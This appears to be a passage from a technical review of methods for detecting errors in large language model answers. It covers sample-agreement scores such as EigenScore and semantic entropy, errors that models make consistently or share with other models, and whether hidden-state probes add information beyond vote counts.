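Lexical similarity doesn't use vectors, so it gives some idea of how much the choice of vector matters. Its AUROC on CoQA fell from 0.75 with LLaMA-7B in the original experiments to between 0.56 and 0.70 in OpenHalDet. Different vectors can't explain that drop, so it must come from the newer models, the sampling settings or the marking of answers (by GPT-4o-mini instead of by similarity to a reference). EigenScore fell further, from 0.80 to between 0.58 and 0.65, and the change of layer and token may account for some of the extra drop.

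*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with settings closer to the original. The team took vectors from layer 17 and drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They tested three ordinary chat models on three question-answering datasets, with two ways of marking the answers. When the models answered without reasoning first, perplexity had a higher AUROC than EigenScore in 12 of the 18 comparisons. EigenScore's early advantage over perplexity therefore seems to have largely disappeared, even when the vectors come from a middle layer.

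Cheng and colleagues also tested the Hidden Score from LLM-Check, which applies a log-determinant to the token vectors of a single response. It measures variation within that response instead of disagreement between samples, so it takes much less compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, it did worse than EigenScore in five of six question-answering comparisons.

#### Where EigenScore does better or worse

EigenScore's performance varied widely between tasks in OpenHalDet. On programming problems, it scored 0.72 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.77 with Llama 3.2 3B, at or very near the top of all the detectors, but only 0.54 with Qwen3 14B. On summaries, it scored between 0.50 and 0.54 for all four models, hardly better than guessing. Low scores would be expected on a task with many acceptable answers, because samples can differ without any of them being wrong.

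The weakest of these results are probably still too high. Li and colleagues used the test answers to decide whether high or low values of each score indicate an error, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.45 would count as 0.55. This rules out AUROCs below 0.5 and inflates results on small test sets. For one model, the HumanEval test set had only 33 responses. If 10 of these were wrong, a random score would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 after this adjustment.

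A larger model did not restore the advantage of comparing samples. On Llama 3.3 70B, perplexity beat EigenScore on all seven datasets that Li and colleagues tried. For someone without the labelled answers that a probe needs, perplexity looks like the better first choice if the model's probabilities are available.

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, also got modest results from EigenScore with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.54 and 0.68 on three question-answering datasets. Unlike with AUROC, the chance level for this measure is the fraction of answers that are wrong, so 0.60 would be no better than chance if the model were wrong 60% of the time.

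Gupta and colleagues' own method, ConFactCheck, scored 0.66 to 0.84 on the same tests. It picks out names, dates and other key facts in an answer, asks the model a new question about each one, and checks whether the replies match. Ordinary sampling asks the original question again instead. The comparison may favour ConFactCheck somewhat, because they used GPT-4.1-mini both to compare the facts and to decide which of the original answers were wrong.

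### What chain-of-thought prompting does to detection

Most of these tests used short answers, but models now often reason at length before answering. Cheng and colleagues first tested multiple-choice questions, where they could measure the probability of each option. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 67% to 88%. After reasoning, the model also gave nearly all the probability to one option, whether or not it was correct. The average entropy over the options fell by 93%, and the AUROC of the option probabilities fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

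That certainty depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that particular sample. In another sample, the model may reason differently and be just as certain of a different option. Reasoning should therefore harm error detection less when a score compares several complete samples than when it uses only one.

The main experiment gives this some support. Cheng and colleagues combined three reasoning prompts, four models, four datasets, two ways of marking answers and eight detectors, giving 768 settings. AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%. If reasoning had no effect, about half would fall by chance, so the overall effect is fairly small. But perplexity got worse in two thirds of its settings, compared with about half for EigenScore.

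Even for EigenScore, the results varied by model. With a simple instruction to think step by step, its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. It fell from 0.65 to 0.55 for the DeepSeek model on HaluEval, another question-answering dataset. (The DeepSeek model normally reasons before it answers, so to get answers without reasoning they had to insert an empty block where the reasoning would go.)

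Sampled answers can disagree even when a model states full confidence in a wrong answer. In one example, a model was asked for Walter Matthau's first film with a prompt that breaks the question into smaller ones. The model gave a wrong answer and cited "reliable sources", and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But 3 of the 15 samples drawn for EigenScore named the right film, *The Kentuckian*.

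A lower AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that more errors go undetected, because reasoning also changes which answers are wrong. It may correct the errors that were easiest to detect and leave the harder ones. On ARC-Challenge, the DeepSeek model made about 33 errors per 100 questions without reasoning and 12 with it. Without reasoning, a detector would have to catch 21 of the 33 errors to leave as few as reasoning does with no detector.

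## When most samples share the same wrong answer

Every measure of spread treats a unanimous set of samples as the safest case, so a unanimous wrong answer can get the same EigenScore as a unanimous right one, as LLaMA-7B's answer about the Stanley Cup showed. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this kind of mistake a self-consistent error and measure how often it happens and how well common detection methods catch it.

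### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues start with the model's greedy answer to a question. If that answer is wrong, they draw 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and use an entailment model to compare their meanings. They call the error self-consistent if all 15 samples mean the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

This definition is strict, because one sample with a different answer makes an error inconsistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will give that answer in only 46% of cases ($0.95^{15}$). Many errors where a large majority of samples share the same wrong answer therefore count as inconsistent.

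Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on SciQ and TriviaQA, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The counts don't show whether larger and smaller models make the same self-consistent errors, since a larger model may correct some mistakes and become more certain of others.

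Tan and colleagues tested detection by mixing correct answers with an equal number of errors of one type. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
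| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy's failure on unanimous errors follows almost directly from how those errors are defined. Their entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have lower entropy, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. Across four models and two datasets, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. (The few values above 0.5 may come from drawing fresh samples to calculate the entropy.) The definition also makes semantic entropy look better on inconsistent errors, because it guarantees that their samples disagree somewhere.

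The probe is more informative. Tan and colleagues trained this small neural network on the hidden states at the last token of answers labelled right or wrong. Its AUROC of 0.79 means hidden states contain some information about correctness even when all the samples agree.

However, comparing the samples' hidden states may not reveal that the shared answer is wrong. Right and wrong answers can form equally compact groups in different places. The probe learns from labels which places tend to go with errors, whereas EigenScore and similar methods only measure how compact each group is. A method that uses hidden states without labels may therefore fail on self-consistent errors much as semantic entropy does.

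Even with labels, the probe did worse on self-consistent errors for every model and dataset, by 0.06 to 0.14 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Tan and colleagues think this suggests that one model's hidden states may not be enough to detect these errors. A better probe, or one trained on more examples, might find more information, so the drop doesn't prove that the information is missing.

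### Asking a second model

Tan and colleagues propose consulting another model because they found that models rarely share self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases.

In this method, the second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe scores the answer from the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores, with the weight chosen on labelled validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87, recovering a little over half of the loss. Across all the models and datasets, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.08.

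Most of this gain may come from the second model being more capable rather than different. With Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 0.836 with a Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama. Adding a much larger model raised it to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B and 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B. These two large models scored almost as well alone, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weight for the original probe was zero.

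#### Different models often make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt that models fail independently. It compares 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

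Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for those similarities, so disagreement between the best models is less likely to expose their mistakes.

The 60% and the 9.6% are compatible because they have different denominators. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues count every question on which the first model makes a self-consistent error, including those the second model answers correctly. If Llama 3.1 70B were wrong on 16% of these questions and repeated Qwen's answer on 60% of those, the overlap would be 9.6%. Tan and colleagues also require the second model to repeat the error in every sample, which lowers the figure further.

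Different models can share the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. If the models had chosen at random, the most popular wrong answer would have received about 23% of the votes. Its actual share varied widely between questions, and sometimes all 37 models chose the same wrong option. A few of those cases could be mistakes in the answer key.

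#### Accuracy matters more than diversity

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing models from different families helps. They asked 15 open models to judge the same claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

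$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces false agreement to 6.8%.

The measurements followed the same pattern. With one type of probe for reading each model's judgement, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

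Using probes to read hidden states instead of text helped more, reducing false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the text. The probes helped because they were more accurate, so hidden states don't seem to provide a more independent check.

Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. This works because asking about the opposite claim adds information that more samples on the original claim would not.

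The check misses models that are wrong but consistent, such as one that wrongly accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller". With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught 30% to 78% of false agreements in text and 5% to 77% of those from probes.

### How much of a wrong consensus is a fixed preference

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues studied why samples agree on a wrong answer. They reanalysed data that Ding collected for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), in which 53 people from a graduate course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (2025) with their own prompts. Each run contained 50 samples for one question. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

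For each run with a wrong majority, Zhang, Tang and colleagues looked at the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model was right and which wrong answers it preferred. They then simulated independent samples with those preferences and kept the simulated runs whose majority was wrong. Their measure, called mechanical coverage, is in effect

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average vote share in simulated runs with a wrong majority}}{\text{average vote share in real runs with a wrong majority}}.$$

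A coverage of 1 means that a fixed preference for certain answers fully explains the agreement. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the reported figures imply that when the majority answer was wrong, it had about 87% of the samples on average, compared with 79% in the simulation, which gives a coverage of about 0.91. If the simulated errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, the average would be below 40%, so the model clearly favoured particular wrong answers.

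Across the GPT-4.1 models and prompts, coverage was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. GPQA is multiple-choice, so every run chooses from the same few wrong options. On AIME, different runs can settle on different wrong numbers, so the other runs predict any one run's preferences less well. When the simulation allowed preferences to vary between runs, it produced 1.4 to 2.1 times as much agreement on AIME as the real data. Varying preferences could therefore account for the gap, but this version of the simulation is not an accurate model of the data because it produces too much agreement.

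#### Why the open models had no gap

Zhang, Tang and colleagues then sampled five open models with one fixed procedure, taking four runs of 32 samples per question. Coverage was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and test. The researchers acknowledge a serious confound. Every GPT-4.1 result came from the course members' varied prompts and every open-model result came from the fixed procedure, so the comparison can't show whether the models or the procedures caused the difference.

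The procedures seem the more likely cause. Separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, so a fixed preference should explain all of their agreement. Coverage should therefore be near 1 for any model, and the small excess comes from estimating preferences with limited data. The GPT-4.1 gap suggests that something changed between runs, such as the prompt, sampling settings or model version. In either case, the method measures how strongly a model prefers a wrong answer but doesn't identify the source of that preference.

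#### What high agreement was worth

The vote share predicted whether GPT-4.1's majority answers were right with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME. In the 20% of runs with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, test and prompt. GPT-4.1's samples all agreed in 227 of its 450 GPQA runs, but only 59% of those answers were right.

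Changing the prompt or other conditions may expose some of these errors. For GPT-4.1-mini, two runs on the same question had different majority answers in 40% of cases on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one GPQA run agreed, the other run's majority differed in 17% of cases.

Other errors persisted across prompts. On GPQA, Ding found that 28% of GPT-4.1's cases were confidently wrong for everyone who ran them. That figure is less striking than it sounds because each question was run only about 2.5 times on average. Some questions also appeared to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key.

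### Reasoning makes wrong answers match more often

GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers, so newer models that do may behave differently. Althoubi isolated the effect of reasoning by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with reasoning on or off. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

The score for each question is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. In the bike-trip example, the wrong answers are 40, 40 and 45, so one of the three possible pairs matches and the score is 0.33. Reasoning raised the average score in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. With the 8B model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA.

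Reasoning also removes many errors, and the ones that remain might be those that were already concentrated. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on only the questions where both modes produced at least two wrong answers. Reasoning still raised the score in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

The overall effect on voting was small because there were fewer errors with reasoning. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it. But agreement became slightly less reliable for detecting wrong answers. With reasoning, its AUROC for the 8B model fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other tests. Users of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but the ones they see are more likely to come with high agreement.

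### When a model has to answer before it has finished

Agreement can also mislead when the samples are not independent. Some systems try to save computation by interrupting a single chain of thought at regular intervals, asking for the current answer, and stopping once several answers in a row agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this method with two reasoning models on competition mathematics. They let each solution run to the end, then asked for an answer at many earlier points without changing the solution.

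DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered correctly in 90.7% of its MATH-500 runs when it finished its reasoning. Stopping it at the first three matching answers, provided none contained a hedge such as "wait", reduced its accuracy to 50.5%.

In one case, the model had to find a cosine whose correct value was −24/25. It was asked for its answer repeatedly as it reasoned, and it answered 0 the first 27 times, through almost half of its reasoning. It then corrected itself and finished with the right answer. Each early zero came from the same unfinished solution with a little more text added, so they were not 27 separate pieces of evidence.

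A model that is asked for an answer has to give one, even if it has not worked anything out yet. To test how much the wording of the request matters, Mo and colleagues interrupted the same solutions with two different wordings. The two wordings got different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a solution, compared with 16% in the final third. If the model had already settled on an answer, the wording should have made little difference.

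Two annotators also labelled 134 cases in which the repeated answers agreed but were wrong:

- In 56.7% of cases, the model had not settled on an answer.
- In 24.6%, it had settled on a wrong answer.
- In 18.7%, the answer was an artefact of the format. For example, the model kept answering "D" to a question that had no options.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary samples that have finished reasoning. The cases came from one model on one test, with a limit of 3,072 tokens and a rule that stopped after only a few matching answers. Mo and colleagues note that unsettled answers are most common under these conditions. A similar problem could affect separate samples if a token limit cuts them off and the system then forces an answer.

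Requiring more matching answers in a row before stopping helped, but it gave up most of the token savings. With twelve required, the rule saved 32% of tokens, and 216 of the solutions it stopped would later have reached a different answer. The model would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these and abandoned a right one in only 16.

Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of a rule that stops early based on repeated agreement alone. None met even their loosest target of saving at least 30% of tokens while losing at most 3.5 points of accuracy. A rule based on the model's confidence at natural breaks in the reasoning did much better, saving 28% of tokens and losing 0.3 points.

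### Whether wrong answers scatter in hidden space

Methods that favour samples with similar hidden states work best if right answers form a compact group and wrong ones scatter. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* that failed reasoning instead forms "coherent clusters" in hidden space.

In one study, researchers sampled several solutions to each problem. At each paragraph break, they averaged the hidden states of the more successful solutions and, separately, those of the less successful ones. The difference between the two averages was a vector they could later add to the model's hidden states to steer its reasoning.

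The evidence for clusters is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of these averages. t-SNE is designed to keep points that are close in the original space close in the plot. It doesn't reliably preserve the size of groups or the distances between them, and with some settings it can show groups in random data. Shi and colleagues report no measurement of clustering in the original space.

The plot also can't show whether the wrong samples for one question scatter, because each point averages several failed solutions. The visible groups might reflect the type of problem or the stage of the solution. The score that separated success from failure also penalized length, so some of the "failures" may have been long solutions with the right answer.

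The steering results are better evidence that failures have something in common. With the best setting, adding the vectors raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 7.5 points across four models. On MATH-500, the 7B DeepSeek model scored 88.0% with the full method and 83.0% when random sampling replaced the comparison of good and bad solutions. This suggests that at least some failures differ from successes in recurring ways, although finding those differences required an answer key.

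This makes it unsafe to assume that wrong answers scatter, though it doesn't establish that they usually cluster. They clearly don't scatter when every sample repeats the same wrong answer, as in the Stanley Cup example. Scatter is more plausible for inconsistent errors because the answers at least differ. A fair test would compare distances among right samples with distances among wrong samples for the same question, separating wrong samples that share an answer from those that don't.

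### Possible causes of a shared wrong answer

Researchers have measured some causes of wrong consensus, while others remain conjectures.

| Possible cause | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions in the training data | Conjectured | Tan and colleagues suggest this but did not test it |
| An attractive wrong option | Preference measured, origin unknown | Zhang, Tang and colleagues reproduced most of the agreement on GPQA from fixed preferences |
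| A shared misreading of the question | Mostly conjectured | Khanbayov and Kurban found errors concentrated in certain types of chart |
| Forced early answers | Measured in unfinished reasoning | Mo and colleagues got different early answers by rewording the request |
| Format artefacts | Measured in unfinished reasoning | Mo and colleagues labelled 18.7% of their 134 cases this way |

An option's position, as well as its content, can make a model more likely to choose it. Ding found that GPT-4.1-mini chose "D" too rarely, whatever the option contained, and that its accuracy on GPQA fell when the options were shuffled. Althoubi reports a drop from 50% to 29%. This drop is surprisingly large, and 29% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it would be good to see the result repeated.

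Misreading is harder to isolate because, if every sample overlooks the same condition in a question, the answers look just like those caused by a false belief or an attractive option. Rewording the question could help tell these causes apart, since a clearer version should correct a misreading but not a false belief.

The causes that researchers have measured are the easier ones to address. A system can let the model finish its output, reject answers of the wrong type, and shuffle the options between samples so that a preference for one letter no longer favours the same answer. None of these changes would remove a misconception, which other models trained on similar text may share. Detecting a misconception will probably require better information, such as a reliable document or a more accurate model.

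## Whether hidden states say more than a count of answers

Hidden states might help predict whether an answer is correct if they contain information missing from signals that are easier to get. Anyone who samples a model several times already has each answer's vote share and each response's text and length, and often the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Call these signals $S$ and a sample's hidden state $H$. Given $S$, hidden states are worth reading only if $\Pr(\text{correct}\mid S,H)$ differs usefully from $\Pr(\text{correct}\mid S)$.

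*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* measures how much hidden states add to signals that are easy to obtain, including agreement between samples. It trains one error detector on those signals and another on the same signals plus hidden states, then subtracts the first detector's AUROC from the second's. A high AUROC for hidden states alone wouldn't show that they add information beyond a count of answers, because a hidden state can also encode the answer, the length of the response and the model's confidence. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks.

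| Task | Hidden states alone | Cheap signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling catalogue codes | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 |

Hidden states alone did much better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice questions, but they added only a tenth as much. Errors in the recall task were codes that don't exist, and models tend to invent the same ones. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicting correctness only from which code it had written gave an AUROC of 0.983.

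The multiple-choice gain of 0.039 is better evidence that hidden states contain information that a count of answers doesn't. But the experiment scored only one response per question, so it couldn't test whether hidden states distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Pooling easy and hard questions

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten samples and a hard one correctly in one of ten. A score based only on the question gives every sample 1 for the easy question and 0 for the hard one.

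Pooling the samples gives ten right and ten wrong, or 100 pairs. The right sample has the higher score in 81 pairs, the same score in 18 and the lower score in one. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{81 + 9}{100} = 0.90.$$

Within either question, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. The score looks excellent but is useless for choosing an answer.

Something similar happens with real probes. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) drew 32 solutions per question from four open models and trained probes on last-layer hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right. The table gives the average AUROC on new questions.

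| Test | Different questions pooled | Same question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Most of what these probes learned was apparently about the questions. The hidden states may still contain other information, since the probes read steps partway through each solution, when its outcome may still have been open. He and colleagues also trained probes on right and wrong solutions to the same question, matched by how far each solution had progressed, and report that these probes ranked solutions better.

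The same problem may explain an odd result from Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*. They trained classifiers on labelled hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a solution was correct. The classifiers did best on the last few tokens of a solution, but on competition problems they also did well above chance on the first few. Hardly any reasoning has happened by then, so the classifiers were probably detecting how hard each problem was.

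Difficulty is still useful for flagging errors. If the nine wrong samples in the toy example all give the same answer, both questions have a vote share of 0.9, and only the difficulty score shows which consensus to distrust. But estimating difficulty may not require hidden states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 points better than prompt features, a gain within the noise of the experiment.

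### Designing a fair test

A test of whether hidden states improve on counting needs at least four things:

- It should compare right and wrong samples of the same question. Samples that give the same answer are either all right or all wrong, so a thousand pairs from ten questions are much weaker evidence than the number suggests.

- The baseline should include the vote share of each sample's answer, the length of the response, token confidence and a classifier that reads the text. These need the same training data and tuning as the hidden-state probe.

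- If the test also pools questions, the baseline should include their difficulty. All samples of a question have to go into either the training set or the test set, or the probe can memorise questions.

- Questions with a wrong majority need their own results. Suppose 100 questions have two sampled answers each, and the majority is right on 80. A score that only detects the larger group puts the right answer first on 80% of the questions, but on none of the 20 where voting fails.

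The probe's position in the response also matters, because a probe applied after the answer may detect whether that answer is correct rather than whether the reasoning is sound.

### The looped-model study

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* comes close to this design. It used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, which means that it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The main task was a set of artificial logic puzzles in which the model is given a few facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

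Kirin first trained probes on everything before the line with the final answer. A later check showed that 56% of the usable responses already contained the correct conclusion before that line. The new tests therefore use only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from responses that hadn't stated an answer by that point.

On the first set of puzzles, this probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, but that baseline included no measure of difficulty. On 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin added features such as prompt length and the number of proof steps to the baseline. The baseline then scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and both together 0.734. The 95% interval for the gain from adding hidden states to the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain might be zero.

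The within-question test used 73 pairs of one right and one wrong response, from 43 of the new puzzles.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 52% |
| Probe on hidden states | 74% |
| Simple classifier on the words | 75% |
| Fine-tuned language model reading the text | 72% |

The probe clearly picked up more than question difficulty, since both responses in a pair answer the same question. But classifiers given the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so the text also contained the information.

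The probe may mostly be detecting how early a response states an answer. In 78% of the pairs of one right and one wrong response to these puzzles, the wrong response stated an answer first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others.

The effect didn't clearly appear elsewhere. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on a related model. Chance was within the margin of error both times.

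Kirin also tested whether the early probe helps once four samples are finished. The baseline used the number of other samples that agreed with each answer, along with length, confidence and question features. Adding the probe made no measurable difference in deciding which answers to withhold, on either the puzzles or GSM8K.

One result suggests that a probe could help where counting can't. Among puzzle answers that every other usable sample agreed with, the probe still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. However, only 36 of these 1,855 answers were wrong. Unanimous answers to a question are either all right or all wrong, so the AUROC has to compare answers across questions, and differences in difficulty may account for some of it.

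### CLUE and the use of past attempts

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, got larger gains by comparing finished solutions with labelled examples from the past. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample solutions to old competition problems, check them against the answer key, and keep 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong ones.

2. For each solution, subtract the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, in every layer.

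3. Average these differences separately for the right and wrong solutions, which gives a "success" centroid and a "failure" centroid.

4. Rank 64 solutions to a new problem by their distance from the success centroid, and take a majority vote among the closest 16.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, this raised accuracy from 56.7% (17 of 30 problems) for a vote over all 64 solutions to 70.0% (21 of 30). The sample is small, but the result is relevant evidence that hidden states add information beyond the vote count. Difficulty can't explain the improvement, because the solutions being ranked all answer the same problem, and the method solved at least four problems that the ordinary vote got wrong.

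The other gains were smaller. The same model went from 11 to 13 correct answers on the 2025 AIME and did not improve on GPQA. An 8B model solved one more problem on each AIME, while a 4B model solved one more on the 2025 test and did not improve on the 2024 test.

Liang and colleagues also used the two centroids to label single solutions as right or wrong. For the 1.5B model on the 2024 AIME, 80.9% of these labels were correct, compared with 58.6% when GPT-4o judged the final response. For a 4B model, 81.1% were correct, but about 79% of that model's solutions were right, so labelling every solution "right" would have done nearly as well.

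CLUE's evaluation lacks a length baseline. Furuya and Tanimura (2026) found in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* that the number of tokens was a competitive predictor of correctness for reasoning models, which tend to write less on problems they get right. A longer solution may also end in a different hidden state, so a preference for shorter solutions could account for part of CLUE's gain.

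#### Why this doesn't show that unlabelled clusters work

Four solutions could have the vectors $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. The first coordinate is 10 for a long solution and −10 for a short one, and the second is 1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one.

With labels, the success centroid is $(0,1)$ and the failure centroid is $(0,-1)$, because averaging cancels the effect of length. The long, correct solution is 10 away from the success centroid and 10.2 away from the failure centroid, so the method classifies it correctly, as it does the other three.

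K-means uses no labels and groups solutions to minimize the total squared distance within groups. This total is 4 when the solutions are grouped by length and 400 when they are grouped by correctness. K-means therefore separates long solutions from short ones, and half the solutions in each group are correct.

CLUE shows that hidden states can contain information about whether an answer is correct, but it needed an answer key to use that information. Even if clustering without labels had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the vectors would not have shown which group was right. Choosing the larger group assumes, as majority voting does, that the majority is correct.

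The models' training may also matter. CLUE helped two models trained by reinforcement learning but did little or nothing for two trained to imitate worked solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that explicit feedback on wrong answers makes correct and incorrect solutions easier to separate. If they are right, checked answers may have helped shape the hidden states as well as locate the centroids.

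### Labelled probes and new kinds of question

Other labelled probes also detect more than surface wording. *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined long responses from Qwen3-8B containing several attempts at the same problem. A probe at the end of each attempt separated correct from incorrect attempts with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that used the words. Within 11 responses that failed and then succeeded, the probe still scored 0.85. But the successful attempt always came later in those responses, so its position may have helped the probe.

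Labelled hidden states also seem to be the strongest of a model's internal signals of correctness. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), they were by far the most accurate of four signals. But each of the other three, which included token probabilities and attention, was right on a third to a half of the cases the hidden-state detector got wrong.

These probes may not work on new kinds of question. In one experiment with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, researchers trained a probe on trivia questions, using the hidden state from before the model wrote anything. The probe predicted the model's success on other tests of knowledge but did poorly on the math problems in GSM8K. A probe can learn to distinguish familiar facts from unfamiliar ones without learning to detect errors in arithmetic.

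#### Correctness or the model's own opinion

Some of what transfers may be the model's own judgement of its answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) drew eight answers per question from four models and kept one right and one wrong answer for each question that had both. Each model then judged whether its answers were correct, and Lu kept only the pairs where the model was confident in both judgements.

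A model usually judges right answers favourably, so a probe trained on correctness may learn to detect that judgement instead. Correctness and judgement differ when the model rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one, as when it gives 197 for 14 × 14 and then affirms that answer.

Lu used the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers as a direction for correctness. Each question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty could not determine the direction. Lu then applied directions from maths questions to film questions, and directions from film questions to maths questions. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones.

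These cases were deliberately unusual, and a probe that detects the model's judgment will still do well when that judgment is usually right. But the same judgment can be obtained by prompting the model, so a fair baseline should include the model's stated judgment of each answer.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find truth in hidden states without labels well before the recent work on clustering samples. Their method, contrast-consistent search (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022), is more constrained than clustering because it uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

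For each yes-or-no question, the method makes one version that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". It subtracts the average vector of each type, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains the probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The other term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

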